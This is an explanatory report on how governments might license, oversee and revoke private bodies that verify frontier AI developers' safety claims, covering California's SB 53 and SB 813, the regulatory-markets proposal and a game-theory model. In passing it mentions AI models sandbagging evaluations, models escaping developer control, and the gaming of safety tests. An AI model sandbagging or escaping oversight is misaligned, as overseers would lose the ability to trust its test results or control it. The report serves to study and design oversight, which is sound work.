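# How governments would license, monitor and revoke private AI verification bodies

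## Who checks the checkers of AI developers

Laws and bills in the United States would have private organisations, called verifiers, check the safety claims of companies that build advanced AI systems. A verifier examines a developer's models or its safety practices and reports whether they meet some standard. A public body decides which organisations may act as verifiers, how closely to monitor them and when to remove one. Its title varies between statutes, but the general term is licensing authority.

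Developers such as OpenAI or Anthropic make claims about their models, and private verifiers test those claims, often with access to material that the public never sees. A licensing authority supervises the verifiers but does not normally examine the models itself. Financial auditing in the United States works in a similar way. Companies publish their accounts, audit firms check them, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the audit firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Some scholars also propose that licensed verifiers compete for developers' business, an idea known as regulatory markets.

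Private verification is attractive partly because the government does not need to employ enough specialists to examine every model itself. But it still has to judge the verifiers, so the arrangement is worthwhile only if judging a verifier is easier than judging a model. That depends on what the verifier does and what evidence of its work an overseer can get.

### What a verifier does

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, requires the largest AI developers to make claims that a verifier could check. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and take in over $500 million a year. Under the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), each company must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models.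 The companies also must not make materially false statements about compliance. SB 53 does not require anyone to hire an outside checker. An earlier version would have required a yearly audit, according to *SB 813* (2026), in which California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzes a later bill.

The verifier's basic job is to check whether the company follows its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) calls this a compliance review and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risk. A company can pass the compliance review and fail the adequacy review, and this is easy when its commitments are so vague that almost any behaviour complies. The paper points to OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of 2023,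 which described its own risk thresholds as "speculative".

The verifier first breaks the framework into separate commitments and decides what would count as keeping each one. It then looks for evidence at increasing depth, starting with organisation charts and published policies, then moving to internal reports, interviews with the staff who carry out the procedures, and finally code and monitoring systems. For example, a framework might promise extra safeguards before release for any model that could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. The verifier would want to know who tested for that ability, how hard they tried to bring it out, when the result reached the people who approve releases, and whether the safeguards were working on release day.

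When auditors run their own tests, Brundage and colleagues want them to put safeguards under strong attack, confirm that the system they test is the one customers get, and watch for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. The value of a favourable result depends on how much access the auditor has. Brundage and colleagues outline four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. Two verifiers can therefore both report "no problems found" with very different levels of assurance.

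Few organisations can do any of this today. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that probably a few hundred people worked in dedicated safety evaluation of frontier models. They found that most outside work measured what models can do and seldom checked specific company claims. Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the Big Four accounting firms, which know compliance work but have little background in frontier AI, with evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which know the models but had never done a compliance review at the time of the comparison.

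### Registration, designation, licence, accreditation

Statutes and papers use these four words for a verifier's standing, and sometimes swap them, though they describe different judgments.

Registration adds a verifier to a public list once it supplies the required information, without anyone judging its competence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a California law that requires a state agency to open an AI Auditor Registry by January 2029. From then on, no unregistered person may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Registration can therefore be compulsory and carry rules of conduct, but buyers still can't learn from the list whether a verifier is competent.

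Designation is a government decision that a body is competent and independent enough to act as a recognised verifier. California's SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces as enacted, creates designated "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) but does not require developers to hire one. This kind of designation is a mark of quality and does not permit anything the law otherwise forbids.

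Without a licence, a verifier is barred from doing the work, or its work does not count towards a developer's legal duty. The closest AI example is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, a federal centre would license verifiers, and large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year.

Accreditation is a formal finding, by a specialised body, that a certifier or laboratory meets a published standard of competence. It gives no legal permission by itself, but a government can require it for designation or a licence. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme that the evaluation field would set up for itself. They also want their PCAOB-like overseer to be able to revoke accreditation, which would make it function much like a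 licence.

Removal needs the same care, because a government can revoke a verifier's designation and a verifier can withdraw a model's certificate. The 2025 version of SB 813 clearly separated the two. According to the digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General designates a private verifier for a renewable three-year term, and the verifier must decertify any AI model that no longer meets its requirements. A verifier loses its own designation because its work was careless, dishonest or compromised, even if every model it certified happens to be safe. Withdrawing many certificates is not a sign of such failings, and a verifier that does so may well be the best one designated.

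The authority can suspend a verifier temporarily or revoke its license permanently. Either action leaves unresolved whether the certificates the verifier has already issued remain valid. Keeping them valid means the public goes on relying on discredited work, but canceling them immediately takes certificates away from developers who did nothing wrong.

### Why verifiers need an overseer

In many audit markets, the company being audited chooses and pays its auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they examine, audits can turn into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Auditors can be biased without realizing it. Homewood and colleagues add that the pressure may be worse for small auditors, since one large client can make up most of their revenue, and frontier AI has only a few large clients.

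Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as money. Philanthropy pays for some AI evaluation, but a donor cannot grant access to an unreleased model. Developers decide who gets that access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research. Researchers who probe models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. An evaluator that publishes a harsh finding may therefore fear losing future access, even if it has never taken a developer's fee.

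Buyers and the public cannot easily correct for any of this, because they cannot see the auditor's work. If a thorough audit and a lazy one both find nothing wrong, they produce the same short summary. The evidence behind the summary is confidential, often for good reason, and the contract may restrict what the auditor can disclose. The lazy audit is also cheaper and less trouble for the developer.

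Homewood and colleagues accept that companies tend to seek out reputable auditors and that auditors have reason to protect their reputations. But reputation can only discipline a verifier if bad work eventually comes to light, and for the risks that matter most here, it may stay hidden for years.

Another reply is to change who pays for the audits, which could be funded by insurers, a pool run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues find these options promising, especially payment by insurers or regulators, but recommend none of them yet because evidence on how well they work is limited. Even a verifier with no financial conflict of interest can be bad at its job, so somebody would still have to check competence.

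The case for overseeing AI auditors still rests mostly on incentives and on the analogy with finance, but it has shaped legislation. Business groups that opposed California's audit registry complained that AI auditors had no professional standards and faced no consequences for misconduct. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for who may audit and how to hold them to account. The gap the business groups described is real, even though opponents of a bill have their own reasons to ask for conditions that nobody can yet meet.

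### Entry, monitoring and exit

A licensing authority decides whether to license a verifier, and for what kinds of work. It then decides how often to check the verifier and what to check. It also decides whether to suspend or revoke the license.

A licensing authority can admit verifiers too freely or too sparingly. If it admits almost anyone, developers can choose the most lenient verifier. If it admits almost no one, developers must queue for a few indispensable firms, and Brundage and colleagues warn that demand for audits beyond what the field can supply encourages corner-cutting. Monitoring is difficult because developers keep changing their AI systems. An audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so a yearly review of a verifier may concern models that no longer exist in the form it tested. The authority can credibly threaten to remove a verifier only if it has admitted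 others that can take over the clients, which is difficult when the whole field has a few hundred specialists.

### Four kinds of evidence

A hypothetical verifier called Oxbow certifies models as resistant to misuse in biology. Its testers, some of them biologists, make 1,000 attempts to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and the model gives forbidden help in three of them. That rate of 0.3 per cent is below Oxbow's limit of 1 per cent, so Oxbow issues the certificate. An authority can look at four things to judge whether Oxbow is any good.

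**Inputs** are the staff, methods and funding Oxbow brings to its work. The authority can read the testers' qualifications and the written test protocol, and can ask what share of Oxbow's revenue comes from the developer whose model it has just passed. Inputs are easy to examine and are the only evidence available about a body that has not yet audited anyone. However, they show only what Oxbow could do, since a virologist listed on its application may have spent just an afternoon on the project.

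**Process** evidence shows how Oxbow did a particular job. The authority can open the file and see which version of the model Oxbow tested, whether the safeguards were switched on, who ruled that a borderline answer was harmless, and whether Oxbow softened its draft verdict after the developer read it. The authority can also carry out a witnessed assessment, in which an official watches the testers at work, though Oxbow will presumably send its best people that day. An official who cannot tell a clever attack from a weak one can confirm that Oxbow followed its protocol but cannot judge whether the protocol was any good.

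**Back-checks** repeat part of the work independently. For AI, Brundage and colleagues suggest having a separate auditor redo an audit with the same access, and measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. A small repeat can miss a problem. Suppose the model's true failure rate under Oxbow's attacks is 1.5 per cent, five times what Oxbow reported and above its limit. If the authority repeats 100 attempts, each independent of the others, it has a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.985^100 ≈ 0.22). With 300 attempts, that chance falls to about 1 per cent, and the authority should expect four or five failures, compared with about one if Oxbow's figure were right.

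Even a large repeat will miss whatever Oxbow never thought to try if it only copies Oxbow's attacks. A better back-check would add new attacks. Both kinds require the developer to keep a copy of the exact version that Oxbow tested, along with its safeguards, and to give the authority access to it.

**Outcomes** are what happens in the world after certification. They matter most to the public, but in biology they are close to useless as a test of Oxbow over any reasonable period. Suppose each model certified by a careless verifier has a 1 per cent chance per year of contributing to a serious incident, and each model certified by a careful one has a 0.1 per cent chance. With four models over five years, the careless verifier has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of a record with no incidents, and the careful one has about a 98 per cent chance. A clean record should therefore barely change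 anyone's opinion of whether Oxbow is careful. An incident would not settle the matter either, because the developer may have altered the model after Oxbow certified it.

Near misses happen more often than actual harm and so provide more information. They include a method for getting round the safeguards published a week after certification, or misuse that a developer logged and blocked. Existing reporting rules do little to collect them. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but for biological misuse the definition requires that harm has occurred, which excludes a successful evasion that hurt nobody. An authority that wanted outcome measures for a verifier like Oxbow would have to define near misses and gather the reports itself. Once the count affected Oxbow's standing, both Oxbow and its clients would have a reason to report fewer of them.

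## The regulatory markets proposal

The most developed scholarly design for licensing verifiers relies heavily on evidence about outcomes, which was nearly useless for judging Oxbow. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, released the design in December 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield 2020) works through the example of commercial drones. A rewritten version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark 2026), turns to the most capable AI models. Clark now works at Anthropic, one of the companies the scheme would regulate.

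Hadfield and Clark start from the problem that a law can require AI to be "fair" or "robust" without specifying much about how a developer's system should perform. Governments have mostly left the details to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark object that many of these details, such as how to weigh efficiency against harm to particular groups, are political choices that should stay with people who answer to voters. They therefore propose that governments choose the results they want and private organisations compete to find ways of producing them.

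The private regulators in the regulatory markets proposal are verifiers with extra powers. They write the technical requirements as well as checking that clients meet them, and the government can authorise these regulators to fine clients.

### From a required outcome to a lost licence

A public body first sets outcomes for a field. Some are numerical and others are principles that take judgment to apply. Hadfield and Clark give examples from three fields and suggest how a government might check each one.

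| Field | Possible number | Possible principle | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Limits on accident rates or congestion | Public confidence in road safety | Track accidents and congestion, and estimate each verifier's contribution |
| Banking | Thresholds for consumers' access to credit | Traceable transactions | Audit random samples of transactions for money laundering |
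| Drones with facial recognition | Limit on the likelihood that malicious users get into the software | Realistic consent to recognition | Try to break into the algorithms or data |

The checks don't always measure the intended outcomes. For example, sampling bank transactions for money laundering won't show whether consumers can get credit. Some checks are also hard to carry out. Before a government can blame a verifier for a fleet's accident rate, it has to work out how much of the difference between two fleets is due to the verifier and how much is due to the cars, the roads and the weather.

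A verifier then applies for a licence in each jurisdiction where it wants to work and must show that its methods achieve the required outcome. For drones, Clark and Hadfield suggest evidence such as the frequency of successful attacks during deployment, performance audits and case studies. The government licenses several verifiers in each field. Companies must hire one of them, but can choose which and can switch.

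The authority continues to test verifiers after licensing them. If a verifier fails, the authority can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Neither paper sets a timetable for reviews, and the only ground for removal that either develops is failure to deliver the outcomes. Both also leave open whether a company may keep an approval from a verifier that has since lost its licence. Clark and Hadfield come closest to addressing this when they suggest that verifiers should have to transfer a client's test sets and results when the client leaves. Their aim is to keep switching cheap, but the transfer would also help a replacement take over a removed verifier's clients.

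Hadfield and Clark say that a realistic threat of removal requires enough technical expertise to evaluate what verifiers achieve and a market large enough to support several of them. They suggest that the government might cap each verifier's market share.

The proposal's fullest example concerns AI models that might help someone make a biological weapon. The government first announces when it expects to license testing companies and the date by which developers must have a contract with one. It then sets up an expert group to assess applicants against the general principle that a testing company's work should warrant "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks can't turn the model into a useful aid for non-state actors trying to produce certain toxins. The group decides what counts as high confidence and state of the art. It gives early guidance, rules on the first applications and then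 re-evaluates the licensed companies, perhaps quite often at first. Over time it adds more specific requirements or numbers.

Hadfield and Clark describe this as a focus on outcomes, which seems to overstate it. The expert group judges how confident it should be in a verifier, and would have to do so from the verifier's methods and test results. In the Oxbow example, that evidence was about inputs and process.

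### Competing on leniency

Companies choose their own verifier, so they might choose a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield argue that verifiers would compete only on cost and efficiency, not on quality, because every verifier must achieve the outcomes the government sets to get and keep its licence.

This reply depends on how well the government can measure the quality of verification. Suppose that thorough testing catches 60 per cent of unsafe models and a cheaper version catches 40 per cent. If the authority can't tell the two apart, the cheaper verifier keeps its licence and takes business from the thorough one, even if nobody is corrupt. The thorough verifier then cuts its testing or shrinks, and quality falls to the lowest level that the authority can't distinguish from good work.

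Hadfield and Clark accept that verifiers might help their clients cheat, but they give reasons why a government could cope. It would supervise perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 companies, and it could draw on data from several of them. Each verifier would also have a reason to expose a rival that was winning customers by cheating. These points are weaker for frontier AI than for banking. There are only a few frontier developers, so the government gains little by supervising verifiers instead, and Hadfield and Clark say that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of verifiers. A verifier also can't easily report a rival's lax test if it never saw the test.

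The most worrying precedent is credit rating, which Clark and Hadfield examine. In 1973 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, began tying brokers' capital requirements to ratings from a few agencies that it recognised. It did not oversee the agencies directly, and it shielded them from lawsuits over inaccurate ratings. During the 1970s the agencies also switched from charging investors to charging the issuers of the bonds they rated. A 2006 law gave the SEC more power over the agencies but barred it from regulating the substance or methods of their ratings. The agencies went on to give top ratings to mortgage securities that very quickly became junk in 2008.

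The economists Ramin Baghai and Bo Becker found that after errors forced the agency S&P to withdraw some ratings, which damaged its reputation, it recovered through leniency, issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. By the time of Clark and Hadfield's paper there were ten recognised agencies, but Moody's and S&P still dominated. So many financial rules relied on their ratings that no one could credibly threaten to withdraw recognition.

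Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, was thinly supervised. The Federal Aviation Administration had let an organisation inside Boeing, staffed by people Boeing managed, do much of the work. Clark and Hadfield argue that independent verifiers would remove this conflict of interest. But independent verifiers could just as easily go unsupervised. Clark and Hadfield also cite a 2015 government report on one inspector who was responsible for nearly 400 people working on the agency's behalf and reviewed the work of nine of them in a year.

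Two other cases look better. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept reports from the same private auditors, and the programme sends observers to some of the audits. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. Clark and Hadfield thought it too early to say whether the audits worked well. The programme also relies largely on quality management standards, so it is evidence that governments can supervise private auditors together, but it offers little evidence about licensing by outcomes.

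In England and Wales, a 2007 law created a Legal Services Board that approves the bodies that regulate lawyers and can seek to cancel their approval. Clark and Hadfield counted nine approved regulators, but there was very little competition between them. Most regulate by professional title, and a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have to requalify. Clark and Hadfield conclude that a better design would make switching easy. Easy switching complicates the leniency problem, because it lets clients leave a strict verifier as well as a revoked one.

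### A game between verifiers and AI companies

In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) use evolutionary game theory to test whether paying verifiers differently would change their incentives. Their model has two populations, 50 verifiers and 50 AI companies. Players copy the strategies of more successful players and occasionally try a strategy at random.

Each verifier chooses to be careful or careless. In the main version, a careful verifier catches an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time and a careless one never does, but being careful costs one unit of profit. The companies race each other in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but adds a risk of disaster. An unsafe company that is caught has to slow to half the speed of a safe one. Each company sees how careful its verifier is, and can choose to be always safe, always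 unsafe, or safe only when its verifier is careful. Bova and colleagues focus mainly on the "dilemma zone", where companies gain from skipping safety work although society would be better off if they didn't.

The government can't see which verifiers are careful, so a flat payment to all of them would not encourage care. Bova and colleagues compare two other schemes. A "bounty" scheme pays a verifier only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" scheme pays every verifier and takes the money back if the verifier misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give these profits:

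| How companies behave | Bounty, careful | Bounty, careless | Vigilant, careful | Vigilant, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the verifier is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row explains most of the result. Under the bounty, a careful verifier that deters companies from taking risks loses money because it has no one to catch. Verifiers learn to be careless, and companies act much as they would with no scheme. Under the vigilant scheme, a careful verifier earns 0.2 in the same situation and a careless one earns nothing, so many verifiers become careful and fewer companies take risks.

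The vigilant scheme isn't perfectly stable. Once companies are safe whatever their verifier does, careless verifiers earn 1.2 and careful ones only 0.2 (top row). Some verifiers then grow complacent, which lets unsafe behaviour return.

Bova and colleagues point out that the model also applies to reputation, since a rating system that credits verifiers for the violations they report could work as a hidden bounty. Under such a system, a verifier whose clients behave well because they fear being caught would look unproductive.

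Bova and colleagues also compare the market with a government that does the checking itself and catches unsafe companies equally often. The government deters every company in the dilemma zone, but it also slows companies in cases where, in the model, speed is worth the risk. The market does less of this because verifiers stop investing where they can't change what companies do. This advantage matters less when more of the harm falls on outsiders. With external harms worth, for example, a fifth of the benefit of getting the technology early, over-regulation becomes much less of a concern.

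Some of the assumptions strongly favour the vigilant scheme. The model assigns each company to a verifier, so no company can shop for a lenient one. Bova and colleagues expect that real companies would pay more for a favourable verifier, but they represent this only by giving careful verifiers lower profits. They also leave out collusion.

The most important assumption is that the government always discovers when a verifier has missed an unsafe company. Suppose instead that it discovers a miss with probability q. When companies exploit careless verifiers, a careless verifier then keeps an average of 1.2 × (1 − q), while a careful one still earns 0.2, so being careful pays better only if q is above about 83 per cent. In general, the payment must be more than 1/q times the extra cost of careful work. If the government discovers one miss in ten, it must pay each verifier more than ten times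 that cost.

Bova and colleagues recognise that the payment scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently, and they suggest that it could estimate verifiers' detection rates from the reliability of existing audits. The government would still have to judge verifiers, but the scheme would let it make better use of the judgments it can already make.

### An opt-in version

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) drops the requirement that developers hire a verifier. Dean Ball, a fellow at the policy organisation Fathom, proposes that the government authorise and oversee private bodies that certify developers who choose to take part. Developers that meet a heightened standard of care would be certified and, in return, protected from tort liability (civil lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse their models.

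The government could authorise as many of these bodies as it thinks fit. Ball wants them to compete on cost, verification methods and technical standards, and he does not say which approach is best because he wants competition to decide that. His proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

Those safeguards would have to be stronger than in Clark and Hadfield's scheme, where the required outcome is the same for every verifier. If standards can differ, a verifier can attract developers by offering an easier one. A developer that finds every verifier too strict can also leave the scheme, and its main reason to stay is the liability protection. A developer that isn't much afraid of lawsuits would have little reason to accept a demanding verifier.

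Lawsuits by people harmed through misuse can reveal what a developer knew and which safeguards failed. If certification blocks those suits, the authority loses a source of evidence about the models its verifiers approved.

Ball would also regulate companies rather than individual models, because developers now update their models almost weekly and the idea of "the model" as a single object may not last. This makes sense for deciding what a verifier should examine, but it leaves fewer cases for judging the verifier. A verifier that certifies four companies has only four certifications to evaluate, however many models those companies release.

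The number of cases will vary a lot between verifiers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) separates the requirements for verifiers from those for the bodies that designate and oversee them. It covers verifiers ranging from established firms to individual consultants, and treats frontier developers and the many organisations that adopt AI as separate markets. A verifier that serves adopters might build up hundreds of cases in a few years, but one that serves frontier developers has too few possible clients to do so.

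### What 60 certifications can show

Suppose an authority oversees two verifiers, one good and one bad, and each has certified 60 models. Each model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious incident if the good verifier certified it, and a 5 per cent chance if the bad one did. The chance that none of the 60 models causes a serious incident is 0.99^60, or about 55 per cent, for the good verifier and 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent, for the bad one. If the authority initially thought a verifier was equally likely to be good or bad, a clean record should make it about 92 per cent confident that the verifier is good.

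At these rates, an authority can use outcomes to decide whether to revoke a licence, though it will still make mistakes. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 allowed revocation when a certified model caused harm. An authority that always revoked after one incident would remove the bad verifier 95 per cent of the time, but it would also remove the good one 45 per cent of the time. If it waited for a second incident, it would remove the bad one about 81 per cent of the time and the good one about 12 per cent.

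If incidents were ten times rarer, at 0.1 per cent for the good verifier and 0.5 per cent for the bad one, their chances of a clean record over 60 certifications would be about 94 and 74 per cent. An authority that started at even odds should then be only 56 per cent confident that a verifier with a clean record is good. Revoking after one incident would catch the bad verifier about a quarter of the time.

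The authority would need about 600 certifications from each of these two verifiers to tell them apart as well as in the first case, which would take 50 years at a dozen a year. A government that set a limit of one incident per 1,000 certified models would need about 3,000 certifications in a row without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that a verifier met the limit, and no new applicant could have such a record.

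Real records would probably be even less informative, because these figures assume that incidents are independent and that both verifiers have similar clients. A single new way to bypass safeguards might work on many models at once. Risky developers might also prefer one verifier, and a careful verifier that accepted difficult clients could end up with the worse record.

Outcome-based licensing looks sensible for harms that happen often, such as fraud, and for car accidents if the fleets are large enough. If 1 per cent of one bank's transactions are fraudulent and 5 per cent of another's, a sample of 1,000 from each should turn up about 10 and 50 cases, which is enough to tell the banks apart. It fails for the rare and severe harms that make people want verifiers for frontier AI, such as mass-casualty attacks, because the authority can't wait for a second attack before it acts.

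### Proxies, principles and entry tests

Hadfield and Clark could reply that their design was never limited to counting accidents. A government could use a proxy measure, something that happens often and should correlate with the harm. For example, it could attack the certified models itself, as they suggest for drones. Suppose attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time against one verifier's models and 5 per cent against another's. Making 600 attempts against each could take days instead of 50 years, and should give about 6 successes against the first and 30 against the second.

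China already uses proxies of this kind for developers. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard under which a generative AI service must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Officials can check these numbers easily, but it is less clear whether they measure anything that matters, and Hadfield and Clark say the effect on the quality of the systems is unknown.

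Proxies can also be gamed. Clark and Hadfield mention car makers that built software to detect an emissions test and adjust the car's performance to pass. A verifier that knew the authority's attacks could train its clients to resist only those. Clark and Hadfield suggest that verifiers keep some attacks hidden from their clients. An authority could hide some from its verifiers for the same reason, though it would need people who could keep inventing new ones.

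Principles avoid the counting problem by asking experts for a judgment, as in the biological weapons example. An expert group can conclude that a verifier's testing is poor before anyone gets hurt. Revoking a licence on that basis is difficult, because a verifier facing closure will demand reasons, and "we no longer have high confidence" is harder to defend than a failed test. The experts are also likely to come from the same small field as the verifiers and developers, and Hadfield and Clark list overlapping professional networks as one way industries capture their regulators.

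An authority that evaluates verifiers before licensing them can reject a bad one before it does any damage. But applicants have the most reason to look careful during that evaluation. In the game model, verifiers grew careless once their clients were behaving well, which an entry test can't detect. The authority would have to repeat the evaluation, each time with staff or advisers who could recognise good testing. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more technical expertise of their own. They think that licensing verifiers might cost the public less than regulating companies directly, but they don't estimate either cost.

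## California's 2025 bill and the Attorney General

The 2025 version of California's SB 813 relied heavily on testing private AI verifiers before they were designated and made few arrangements for what came afterwards. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in February 2025 to cover occupational therapists' records, then replaced its text on 26 March. The new text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025), required the state's Attorney General, its elected chief law officer, to designate private verifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs). MROs would certify AI models and applications for developers who volunteered, and a certificate would provide a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage.

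Fathom, the policy organisation where Dean Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill, which in California means it promoted the bill from outside the legislature. Ball and Gillian Hadfield both advised Fathom, so SB 813 was partly an attempt to turn their ideas into law. In Clark and Hadfield's scheme, the government would set a single outcome for every verifier. SB 813 instead let each MRO develop its own standards. The Attorney General would decide whether an MRO's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", a phrase the bill did not define.

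### The applicant's plan

An applicant had to submit a plan that explained its approach to ten matters:

- auditing models and applications to verify that developers took "heightened care" and followed best practices, both before and after release
- mitigating high-impact risks, namely cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape a developer's control
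- getting developers to disclose risks, incidents and mitigation work to the MRO
- setting the scope and duration of each certificate, and how large an update would require a new one
- collecting data for public reports without exposing trade secrets or creating antitrust problems
- using outside "security vendors" to test models, if it meant to, and training and certifying those vendors
- protecting whistleblowers at certified developers
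- dealing with developers that fell short after certification
- reporting wider social risks and benefits that came up in audits
- working with federal authorities and other states

The Attorney General then had to weigh the applicant's personnel, its independence from the AI industry, whether it served a particular segment of that industry, and the quality of its plan. The quality of the plan included the "viability and rigor" of the applicant's evaluation methods and the adequacy of its proposals for developing measurable standards.

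Nearly all of this is evidence about inputs, like Oxbow's staff list and test protocol. An applicant did not need to have audited anybody, and its standards could still be unwritten as long as it had a plan for writing them. Relying on such evidence is hard to avoid for a first application, but a designation expired after three years, and the bill applied the same factors when an MRO reapplied. An Attorney General could presumably have considered the MRO's record when judging the rigour of its methods, but the bill did not require it.

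Security vendors put the Attorney General even further from the testing. Under the bill's definition, either an MRO or a developer could hire a vendor. The office might therefore judge an MRO's plan for training a vendor to test a developer's model, but never see the tests.

The press release from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, described MROs as nonprofits whose standards would be public. The bill's March text, however, did not require an MRO to be a nonprofit or to publish its standards.

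### What the Attorney General would see afterwards

Once a year, each MRO had to report to the Attorney General and the Legislature. The report had to cover:

- the capabilities of AI models and their observed and potential social effects, in aggregate
- whether existing evaluation resources and mitigation measures were adequate
- the developers and security vendors it had certified
- the aggregated results of its assessments
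- the remedial measures it had prescribed, and whether developers and vendors had complied
- risks other than injury and property damage

Much of this is about the state of AI and is little help in overseeing the MRO. The list of certifications and the record of remedial measures would probably have been the most useful parts. If an MRO had certified 40 applications and never prescribed a change, the Attorney General would have had a reason to look more closely.

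SB 813 did not let developers certify themselves, but it required each MRO to audit its own independence every year and send the Attorney General the findings. The audit covered the MRO's board, its funding sources, whether it had the resources to carry out its plan, and how far civil society representatives took part in its evaluation and reporting.

The bill also required an MRO to keep documents related to its work for ten years. These records could have been the bill's best source of process evidence, because an overseer could have used them to reopen an old audit after something went wrong. However, the bill did not expressly give the Attorney General a right to inspect them. The office has general powers to investigate, but someone would probably have had to give it a reason to use them.

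### Five grounds for revocation

The Attorney General could revoke a designation on any of five grounds, and the bill set no timetable for checking whether one applied.

| Ground | What might prove it | Who would hold the proof |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is "materially misleading or inaccurate" | Staff, funding or methods that differ from those in the plan | The MRO, and people or firms named in its plan |
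| The MRO "systematically fails to adhere to its plan" | Files from enough audits to show a pattern | The MRO, its vendors and its clients |
| A "material change" compromises its independence from the AI industry | New funders, new directors, or growing reliance on one client | The MRO, its donors and its clients |
| "Evolution of technology" has made its methods obsolete | New tests or attacks that expose problems in models it passed | Outside researchers, rival MROs and developers |
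| A model or application that it certified "causes a significant harm" | Proof that the system caused the harm, and how serious it was | The developer, victims and investigators |

A misleading plan is the easiest of these grounds to prove, at least when the plan makes specific claims. If it lists a virologist as a full-time tester, a phone call might be enough to check. But a vague plan is hard to prove inaccurate, so an MRO that promised only to use "leading methods" would face little risk on this ground. That gave applicants some reason to make fewer specific commitments.

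Proving that an MRO systematically departed from its plan takes more files. Suppose an MRO skips a promised test in one audit out of five. With ten randomly chosen files, the Attorney General would have about a 62 per cent chance of finding at least two audits that lacked the test. The MRO could still argue that two lapses were not systematic. An MRO with only a few frontier developers as clients might not have ten files.

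Loss of independence is usually gradual. An MRO might start with philanthropic money, then earn a tenth of its income from a large developer, then a third, then half. The bill did not say which of these steps would be "material", and the MRO would be the first to judge, in its own audit. Because this ground for revocation required a change, the Attorney General might have had no ground to act against an MRO that had been too close to the industry from the start and had honestly disclosed this when it was approved.

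Obsolete methods are different because the MRO may have done nothing wrong, and the evidence is more likely to come from outside it. A researcher might publish a way around the safeguards of several certified models, or a competing MRO might show that its own tests catch failures that the older tests miss. The Attorney General's office would then have to decide whether the result undermines the MRO's methods in general or exposes a flaw in a few models, which is probably the hardest technical judgment the bill requires.

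The bill required an MRO to "implement the plan submitted" and had no procedure for updating a plan before the three years were up. If the technology changed, an MRO risked revocation for obsolete methods if it kept to its plan, and for departing from the plan if it abandoned those methods. An applicant could have guarded against this by writing a way of updating its methods into the plan, but the Attorney General could not modify a plan to add one.

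Significant harm was the only ground for revocation based on outcomes. It did not require fault by the MRO, so it risked removing a good verifier over one rare incident. But the Attorney General "may" revoke, so the office could have excused a careful but unlucky MRO. The bill did not specify whether the ground covered harm that occurred after a customer had altered the model or after the MRO had withdrawn its certificate.

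Evidence of harm would also have reached the MRO before the Attorney General. Each plan had to include a way for developers to report incidents to the MRO, but the bill did not require the MRO to pass individual reports on to the Attorney General. The MRO would have had a reason to withhold a serious incident, since reporting it might have led to the loss of its designation. Unless the harm made the news, the Attorney General might have learned of it only as part of an aggregate figure in the next annual report.

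### Certificates after a revocation

The bill did not say what would happen to certificates issued by an MRO that later lost its designation. The defence in court depended on whether the model "was certified by an MRO at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". An MRO is by definition an entity that the Attorney General has designated, so on one reading all its certificates would lose their legal effect on the day of revocation. On another reading, a certificate validly issued before then would remain valid until it expired or somebody withdrew it, but the issuing body would no longer have any duty to withdraw it.

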